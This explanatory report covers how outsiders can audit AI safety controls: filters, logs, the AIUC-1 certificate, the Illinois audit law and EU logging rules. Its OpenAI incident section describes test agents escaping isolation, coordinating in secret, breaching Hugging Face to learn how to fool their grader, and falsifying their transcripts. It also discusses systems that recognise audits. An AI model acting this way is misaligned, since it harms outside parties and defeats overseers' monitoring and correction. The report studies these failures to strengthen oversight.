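The industrial calculation assumes that dangerous events happen at random times, so 1.1% is the chance that the control is broken when a tank happens to overfill. An attacker who sends a forbidden request every day will find almost any failure that lasts longer than a day. This roughly doubles the risk, to about 2.2%, which is the chance that the control fails at some point in the quarter. Someone inside the company who can turn off the filter doesn't need to wait for a failure, so the average doesn't measure that danger.

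A pass on 31 March is evidence that a control worked in the preceding weeks only if a failed control stays failed until the next test. But a scoring program that times out under heavy load may return zero for an hour, let every request through and then recover on its own. An engineer can also undo a bad update the same afternoon. For failures of this kind, a passed test is evidence about little more than the minutes in which it took place.

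### Why an auditor needs both

A log is much better suited to catching such short failures. If the filter records every request, an hour of timeouts appears as a long run of zero scores, and a wrong threshold appears as a different policy version with its start and end times. An auditor can find both in June even if the filter recovered in April. The auditor doesn't need to sample the entries, since a program can read them all.

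A test request can expose faults in the log itself. If the filter records "blocked" but the application still delivers the answer, the auditor sees it. The auditor also knows the request took place, so a log that omits it is incomplete.

Audit tests and logs together can support a stronger claim than either can alone, much as measurements and seals do in nuclear safeguards. Suppose the filter passes a thorough test in January and another in March, and the log shows the same code and settings throughout, with no unusual scores or gaps. The auditor then has grounds to apply the two results to the weeks in between, as far as the log can be trusted.

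Both methods miss some failures. If the bulk interface writes no log entries and the auditor doesn't know it exists, the log will have no gap and every test request will pass. Like the 10% of industrial failures that the proof test misses, this one can last for the life of the system. Finding it requires a second writer or a complete list of the routes to the model.

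## Scheduled outside audits of AI: the AIUC-1 certificate and the Illinois audit law

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents that combines a yearly audit with outside tests at least every three months. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup with an interest in insuring the agents it certifies, launched it in 2025. The certificate is voluntary, but an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the certificate nor the law clearly requires the outsiders to establish what a control did with every live request.

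### What AIUC-1 audits and what it tests

The standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the certified voice AI company ElevenLabs. Which ones apply depends on what the agent can do, so a voice agent faces different tests from one that writes code. The certificate lasts 12 months, after which an auditor reviews all the controls again.

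AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the text of the July 2026 release. It calls for tests at least every three months in six areas:

- adversarial inputs, such as attempts to talk the agent out of its rules
- harmful outputs, such as offensive content or high-risk advice
- outputs outside the agent's intended scope
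- other high-risk outputs that the company has listed for its own agent
- hallucinations, or invented facts
- tool calls that exceed the agent's authority

The yearly audit covers the remaining controls, such as access rights, input filters, logs and plans for responding to failures. The audit firm Sensiba reports that an accredited auditor must review production code, configuration and logs.

The standard calls for "expert third parties" to run most of the quarterly tests. Under the current certification model, AIUC runs the recurring tests itself, while accredited audit firms assess the other controls. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first accredited firm, describes the same division of work.

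AIUC-1 also covers changes to a system, which cause most software failures. Companies must name the changes that need formal approval, including adding or removing guardrails, and test the system before such a change goes live. But the company runs these tests itself, and it may make many updates between outside tests. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that banks reassess the affected controls after any change to a model, system prompt or guardrail.

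### Tamper-evident logs as an option

Requirement E015 obliges companies to keep logs of the agent's activity. Under the standard, a company *should* record inputs, processing steps and outputs, and store them with suitable retention periods and access controls. It *may* also make the logs tamper-evident. This optional control calls for logs that outsiders can verify and in which gaps, omissions and reordering are detectable, which goes beyond a plain log chain. Because the control is optional, a company can earn the certificate with an ordinary database that its own staff can edit.

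myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, an unofficial copy of an earlier version, lists the evidence auditors typically accept. For logging in general, this is a screenshot of the code or settings, or a few example entries. For tamper evidence, it is a screenshot or document describing the safeguard, such as the settings of write-once storage. This is all evidence of design and doesn't show whether the log stayed intact through the year. The copy lists the logging check as every 12 months, so the quarterly visits don't show this either.

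AIUC-1 treats filters similarly. A company should place an automated filter in front of the model, but logging the requests it flags, documenting its thresholds and measuring its accuracy are all optional. For misuse involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the recommended evidence is the model developer's own test results, and live monitoring is optional. A filter that blocks requests for help with such weapons, like the one with a threshold of 0.80, could therefore receive little outside attention unless the company listed weapons misuse among the risks for the quarterly tests.

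AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is stricter than the mandatory controls in AIUC-1. AIUC recommends that banks rely on records of what an agent did, including tool calls, human approvals and "policy-gate outcomes", rather than on the model's own account of its reasoning. AIUC-1 requires records of tool calls, but logging the full chain of an agent's actions and approvals is optional.

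### Test results and claims about live traffic

ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Limebear doesn't give pass rates, although according to the guide, the process produces them and companies receive a full audit report. So the most detailed published result is a count of tests, and customers can't tell from it how often the agents failed.

Even a perfect score would leave some uncertainty. The 14 categories averaged about 417 tests each. If an agent passed all 417 tests in a category, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence. That would allow up to about 700 failures in a quarter with 100,000 such requests. The calculation treats the tests as independent, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, points out that a library of more than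 5,000 scenarios contains many variants of the same attacks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

More importantly, these tests measure how the whole agent behaves, not whether one control acted as specified. Suppose a tester sends a forbidden request that scores 0.91 while the filter is off. The model may refuse on its own, so the agent passes even though the enforcement claim is false. The agent can also fail when the filter works as specified, if the filter correctly lets through a reworded request that scores 0.60 and the model answers it. To connect a test to the claim, the tester would need the filter's score and decision for each request as well as the final answer.

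One of AIUC's examples comes closer to checking enforcement. A company wants to prevent an agent from making unauthorized refunds. To show that the control exists, it provides the settings that restrict the agent's tools and limit transactions, along with records of the agent's tool calls. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. If the limit were $100, an auditor could also compare every refund in the quarter's records with that limit and check those records against the ones the payment company keeps separately. This would test the control's operating effectiveness, but AIUC's example doesn't include it and uses the tool-call records only as proof that the company keeps them.

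AIUC similarly distinguishes a certificate from evidence that a control works. According to its submission, certification ordinarily indicates conformity with specified criteria, while an assessment of a particular deployment examines whether the controls are suitable there and, where relevant, operate effectively. AIUC adds that neither guarantees safety.

### What follows a failed test

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, so there needs to be a rule for what happens if an agent fails a test during that time. Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no procedure for fixing a failure and no grace period, and advises companies to ask their auditor. The standard requires companies to document results and remedial work. For adversarial tests, it also recommends assigning someone to fix each problem by a deadline based on its severity. But these steps don't determine whether the certificate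 remains valid during the repair, which customers also need to know.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also recommends checking which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the company chooses what to submit. A certified customer service agent may share a brand name with an uncertified agent that can issue payments.

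### The insurer as tester

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that companies can get once certified. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, AIUC's team also helps the company close gaps in its policies and technical safeguards before the tests. AIUC then examines work it helped with, so a harsh result would partly reflect on its own advice.

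AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be accurate. An ordinary auditor collects the same fee whether or not the client later causes harm, but AIUC would suffer from losses on agents it had wrongly passed. The description of *AIUC-1*, a Zeno.FM podcast episode with cofounder Rajiv Dattani, says the tester has "skin in the game". It adds that a test made up of thousands of automated attacks is hard to reduce to a formality, since an agent either withstands them or doesn't. This second argument has some force, because a fixed set of attacks leaves less room for lenient judgment than a review of policy documents, provided that the company cannot narrow the scope until little remains to attack.

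The strength of the financial incentive depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, a licensed insurer issues the policies and bears the liability, while AIUC earns commission on the premiums and may earn more if losses are low. As an invented example, suppose AIUC earns $15,000 in commission on a policy and would lose a $5,000 bonus if the agent caused a claim. If the chance of a claim is one in ten, certifying the agent brings in $15,000 and costs AIUC $500 on average. The incentive would be much stronger if AIUC paid the claims itself. The insurer could also end the partnership after heavy losses, which might worry AIUC more than losing the bonus.

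Insurers also benefit from accuracy only about losses that lead to claims. For a claim to be made, somebody must notice the harm, trace it to the agent and have a policy that covers it. If a filter lets a dangerous answer through and the user is pleased with it, nobody files a claim. An insurer can also cover a risky agent at a higher premium, so it has a reason to know the risk but not necessarily to set strict certification standards.

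AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". This problem could easily affect a standard whose tests all come from one company, because any attack missing from the company's library would be missing from every certified agent's test.

### The Illinois law

Illinois is the third US state to regulate the largest AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

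The Illinois act covers *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Only developers of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million must be audited. They must also publish and follow a framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and describes the measures against it. An earlier version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website defined a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model could contribute to such harm by giving expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons, so the measures in a framework could well include a filter against requests for that help.

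Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists four tasks for the auditor:

1. Evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the act.
2. Assess its internal controls and governance.
3. Identify material deviations from the requirements.
4. Recommend improvements where appropriate.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, quotes narrower wording, under which the developer must hire "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks. The difference matters less than it seems for a safety filter, because that section requires developers to carry out their own framework.

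The law's list of audit tasks doesn't include sending test requests, sampling live traffic or reading a log, and an auditor could assess internal controls mainly from documents and interviews. Cooley nevertheless reads the law as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works. The strongest basis for real tests is probably the requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors who rely on a control must test whether it operated effectively, but AI auditing has no comparably established rules. As worded, the act requires a review against the developer's own framework, and it requires tests of controls only as far as professional standards do.

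The audit's value as evidence therefore depends heavily on how the developer writes its framework. A developer that wants an easy audit has a reason to write a vague one, although regulators may object if it says too little. The substantial compliance standard also allows exceptions, so a developer could still comply after a failure that contradicts its enforcement claim.

The act is stronger on independence and publication. Auditors must have relevant expertise and no specified conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state attorney general and the emergency management agency. LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), also mentions rules on the auditor's access and on keeping audit results. Latham & Watkins puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million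 for later ones, which is at most 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest developer that must be audited.

A yearly audit will find many failures late, but the act requires developers to report some information sooner. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also summarize the risks of using frontier models internally, normally every three months. These reports come from the developer, so they can include only failures it has noticed and chosen to disclose.

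### Article 12 and the draft logging standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to log events. The logs should help identify risks and major changes, and let the provider and users monitor the system. Lawmakers postponed the duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk, so Article 12 may never apply to its filter.

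The article does not require tamper evidence or a second writer. Technical standards, several of them now in draft, will supply much of the detail. The record-keeping part of *prEN 18229-1* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, has clauses on identifying the events to log, reassessing that choice continually, and storing the records. A draft from the international bodies ISO/IEC covers secure storage, access controls and third-party access. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a draft in which ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human intervention each trigger logging.

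Whether a log is complete depends on which events it is supposed to record. A provider that chose to log only blocked requests could have a complete log by its own definition, with no record of the requests its filter wrongly allowed. A good standard would therefore require an entry for every decision a safety control makes, including decisions to allow a request.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more demanding log format and cites the EU's logging duty as a reason. Each record names the agent, the type of action and its outcome, and includes a SHA-256 hash that links it to the previous record. Signatures are optional. The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards, and it expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it. As with any log chain, an outsider would still need to keep checkpoints.

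| | AIUC-1 | Illinois act | EU AI Act, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Companies that volunteer an AI agent | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Outside check | Yearly audit, tests at least every three months | Yearly audit from 2028 | None in the article |
| Tests of the running system | Required | Not among the tasks Cooley lists | None in the article |
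| Logs | Required, with tamper evidence optional | Not among the duties Cooley lists | Required, with no mention of tamper evidence |
| Publication | No duty to publish test results | Summary and redacted audit report | No duty to publish logs |

A company subject to all three could still keep a log that its own staff can edit, and its auditor might never compare that log with an outside record.

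### Who audits the auditors

Customers and regulators need to know how thorough an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditor. With such levels, readers could tell a review of documents from a close inspection of live systems. The Illinois act has no such grades, so two published reports could be based on very different amounts of work.

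Scholl objected in July 2026 that auditors who compete for customers will favor speed and low cost. Zeltser reports the same pressure in the market for SOC 2, a common audit of companies' data security, where promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged its credibility. AIUC-1 companies also choose their own auditor. Limebear advertises that certification typically takes four to eight weeks, and that one customer of ElevenLabs finished in four with less than two hours of engineering work to set up the tests. Scholl's objection would lead one to expect this kind of selling point, but a short process isn't necessarily a poor one, especially since that customer was building on a platform that had already met many of the requirements.

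BF Borgers, an accounting firm in Colorado, shows how badly an audit market can fail. In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the firm and its owner with deliberate failures in audits and reviews that went into more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC, staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The papers recorded planning meetings that never happened and approvals by a reviewer who had not reviewed the work. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a total of $14 million and accepted a permanent ban on auditing companies for SEC filings.

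This supports part of Scholl's argument. Copying last year's file is about the fastest and cheapest way to do an audit, and hundreds of clients kept using the firm. But the case doesn't show that clients chose the firm for its speed or price, or that competition caused the fraud. Other firms faced the same market without copying their files on this scale. The prospect of lawsuits and penalties also didn't deter BF Borgers, which is some evidence against AIUC's argument that a financial stake keeps a tester careful.

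The evidence of BF Borgers' fraud was in its working papers, which investors never saw but regulators could demand. The firm's audit reports were already in public filings, so publication would not have been enough to expose it. Assurance levels alone would not have helped either, because the firm already claimed to follow the detailed standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator for auditors of listed companies. A dishonest AI auditor that invented its working papers could claim the highest assurance level as easily as the lowest.

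An audit regime for AI therefore needs someone with the power to inspect auditors' work. AIUC accredits its own auditors. In Illinois, two state offices receive the audit reports, but Cooley's summary doesn't mention any body that would routinely inspect the working papers behind them. AI auditing has one advantage over accounting, because an auditor's test requests should appear in the operator's log, and an inspector could compare the two sets of records. An auditor who copied last year's results and changed the dates would have no matching requests from this year, unless the operator helped invent them.

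### When the system can recognize a test

An honest and thorough auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the system behaves differently during the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had equipped about 482,000 diesel cars with software that could recognize an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive. The cars used their full emission controls during a test, but on the road the software made the controls less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

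The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they described a configuration that drivers hardly ever used, and repeating the test every month would have produced the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads.

An AI system can detect a test even more easily. If the auditor uses a special account, one line in the settings can send its requests through a stricter filter. An engineer could also make the test account different without intending to deceive, for example by giving it the latest policy version while customers remain on an older one, or by exempting it from the load limits under which the filter normally times out. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC's tests measure performance in production, which is better than testing a separate copy, but a test account in production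 can still have settings that no customer has.

An auditor can make some test requests harder to recognize by sending them at irregular times from ordinary paid accounts that it hasn't identified to the operator. The auditor can also check whether the log shows the same policy hash for those requests, the official test account and ordinary customers. Different hashes would reveal separate settings, but matching hashes would be weaker evidence that the settings are the same, because the operator writes the log and could record one hash for everyone while applying different rules.

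## OpenAI's containment failure of July 2026 and the outside reviews

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The environment was supposed to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI's belief that it did so was in effect an enforcement claim about containment rather than filtering.

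In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to produce a working attack on it. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without its usual safety filters, to measure the most its models could do. This left isolation as the main safeguard.

The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages from a shared internal service. They found flaws in this service that gave them an indirect route to the internet, and they also used the service to leave messages for each other. On 9 July the network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect, and the agent then reached the internet through the package service. An auditor who tried an ordinary connection that day would probably have seen the controls block it.

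### Alerts that did not stop the attack

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service | Around this time, an internal team notices forbidden internet access and a message on the agents' improvised board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports that something is scanning the research network | Staff trace this to ExploitGym and the message board, but advise that the run need not stop |
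| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brings down the package service | Staff find that agents have administrator control of it, rebuild it and block the routes they know about |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, a day after cyber tests resume | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, run code on its systems and copy private data | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The next day, OpenAI asks as a customer whether its own data is affected |
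| 19 July | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff begin stopping the test five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare their findings | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and announces this the next day |

OpenAI's staff thus knew of the message board about six weeks before the attack. On 27 June the alarm worked and the investigation found the right cause, but the run continued. When the package service broke down a week later, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the board or its importance, according to OpenAI.

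The repair also appeared to work at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but about 35 hours later, agents got through by exploiting a different flaw. Testing right after the change was not enough, because the agents kept looking for routes that nobody had thought to test.

OpenAI already had programs that searched its models' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, for signs of misconduct. It had focused them on coding agents used inside the company rather than on research runs like this one. The alert that finally led to the discovery on 19 July concerned an intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

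The two companies then needed each other's records to work out what had happened. Hugging Face had a second record of the events because it was the victim, not by design. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face knew the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but not who was responsible. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

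ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the disclosure prompted a series of admissions of similar incidents, including the hacking of an Australian government website. OpenAI has since searched the records of millions of past runs. It found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents had risen sharply in one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. The evidence had been in the transcripts since training, but nobody had searched for it.

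OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning. But it is easier to design a monitor to catch a known attack than a new one, and an earlier page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, staff should have paused the test after the 27 June alert if they had classed it as serious.

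### How outside researchers reconstructed the attack

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on two records: a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions.

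The test had launched tens of thousands of agents, so it mattered which transcripts the researchers received. OpenAI first provided about 285 that matched keywords connected with the attack. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched the transcripts for the main board's location and shared the 1,196 that matched, some of which were in the first set. This search was well suited to finding agents that used the board, but it would miss any that worked alone or communicated only by other means.

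To check whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, since a measured 95% could mean a true share of about 89% to 98%.

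Financial auditors test completeness in much the same way, but here OpenAI had supplied both records, and the researchers could not search its systems themselves. The test also does not cover messages that agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages sent through the package service. The researchers found this estimate consistent with their own understanding but did not investigate it carefully.

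Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had an impossible task. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. The agents' reasoning shows they expected a scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

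### Transcripts that the agents had altered

The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. One recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but could not rule out more careful forgeries. As with aider's false records, a log chain would not have exposed any of the cases they found.

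OpenAI writes in its report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless OpenAI was describing different runs or its monitors read a different log from the one it gave the researchers. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task. An auditor would need to determine which log is authoritative before relying on either.

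Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the researchers had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol analyze them. They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected any.

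### What the review left out

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part and what the agents did, thought and concealed. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The review therefore provides good evidence that the isolation failed, but it doesn't examine why staff let the run continue on 27 June, which an auditor of the control would probably ask about first. The published account of the alerts comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on that account to report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

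METR has proposed a fuller kind of investigation that would also cover whether particular training runs caused the behavior and whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

METR accepted no payment apart from the computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the researchers could describe their terms and say whether a removal affected their conclusions. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. OpenAI also allowed them to publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

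The researchers write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell how differently they would have worded the report if OpenAI had been required to let them in.

### METR's test of the monitoring system

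A separate exercise came closer to an audit of a safety control. From 21 July to 11 August, a METR employee and a Redwood employee looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misconduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). They could read the code and the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen employees. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

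OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. The findings also describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. They therefore can't confirm OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the attack in time.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organizations as its first *embedded assessors*, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*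 give some of the terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists further restrictions.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether this would be detectable | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to and may withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
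| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |
| METR | Alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for an alignment assessment |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

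METR's monitoring assessment is the most relevant to claims that a control was enforced correctly. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring had also been weakest in research runs. Assessing the monitoring in the largest such run could show whether OpenAI has fixed that weakness.

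Critics say the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

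OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program does not fulfill the pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, is harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of it.

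The limits on conversations matter a great deal for this kind of failure because agent transcripts can show that agents left their environment, but not why a person on call decided on 27 June that the test could continue. Those reasons are more likely to be in staff messages and memories. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to tell when a restriction has left a question unanswered.

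### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models also escaped test environments and entered outside organizations' systems. It has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic promises access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and speak with staff.

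The dispute is mainly about money. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The joint business is a greater concern than the fee, since companies also pay their own financial auditors, but a critical report here could put far more than the fee at risk. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and says it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

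A company can still influence an outside review it doesn't pay for. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR said the summary covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, not its alignment.

### What a routine audit would have found

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so an audit limited to products would have missed it.

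A quarterly audit of the research environment might have done better, depending on its date and method. An auditor who visited on 31 March would have found no trace of the problem, because the first file that OpenAI knows its agents left on the package service dates from 20 April. On 30 June, eleven days before the attack, the ordinary internet connection would probably have passed a check. But an auditor who asked that day how staff had resolved recent alerts could have found the decision, made three days earlier, to let the test continue. This would have required only someone with the authority to question the decision, not a new technical test or a tamper-proof log.

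The reviewers in August already knew which company the agents had attacked and where the agents had left their messages, so they could search the transcripts for both by name. A routine auditor in June would have faced the same mass of transcripts without knowing what to look for, though the alert of 27 June would have been a good place to start.

A review that starts from a known incident can't show how often the isolation failed in other tests. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. To estimate the failure rate independently, an auditor would have to sample at random from all test runs, including those with no suspected failure.

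## How an auditor would test one quarter of enforcement

An auditor with no known incident to start from must test the control directly. The operator, numbers and findings in this section's example audit are invented, but most of the tests come from standards auditors already use.

The operator claims that from 1 July to 30 September its filter blocked every request it scored at 0.80 or above, before any output reached the user. A gateway run by the operator's cloud provider sits between users and the operator's systems, and the operator can't edit the gateway's records. The gateway counted 40,000,000 requests in the quarter. The filter's log holds 39,999,100 decisions, of which 20,000 have a score of 0.80 or above.

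### Agreeing on the test first

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for independent checks of statements other than financial accounts, fits this job best. The American PCAOB gives more detail in *AS 2201*, on testing a company's controls over its accounts, and *AS 2315*, on sampling. AS 2201 needs some adapting because it leads to an opinion on whether controls are effective on one date, usually the end of the year. For a claim about a whole quarter, the more useful rule is that auditors who want to rely on a control when they audit the accounts need evidence that it worked during the entire period for which they rely on it.

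Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may accept a job only if the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is likely to be available. If an operator refuses access to the gateway's records at the outset, and the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion without them, the auditor must normally decline the job. Zhao and colleagues adapted their four elements of a checkable claim from these preconditions. Here the two sides settle all four in June, as follows.

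| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 4, and any later version whose hash the operator sends to the auditor before using it |
| Scope | All requests through the public interface from 1 July to 30 September |
| Records the operator writes | The filter's log, and the text of each request, which it deletes after 30 days |
| Record the cloud provider writes | The time and hash of each request, and the time, length and hash of everything sent back |
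| Records the auditor keeps | A checkpoint of the log from each evening, and a list of seeded requests |
| Decision rule | The claim is false if one request that scored 0.80 or more received anything except the standard refusal |

The decision rule is stricter than the one used in accounting. Under AS 2201, a control can sometimes fail and still count as effective, because no control gives absolute assurance. But this operator claimed that the filter blocked every such request, so a single failure makes the claim false.

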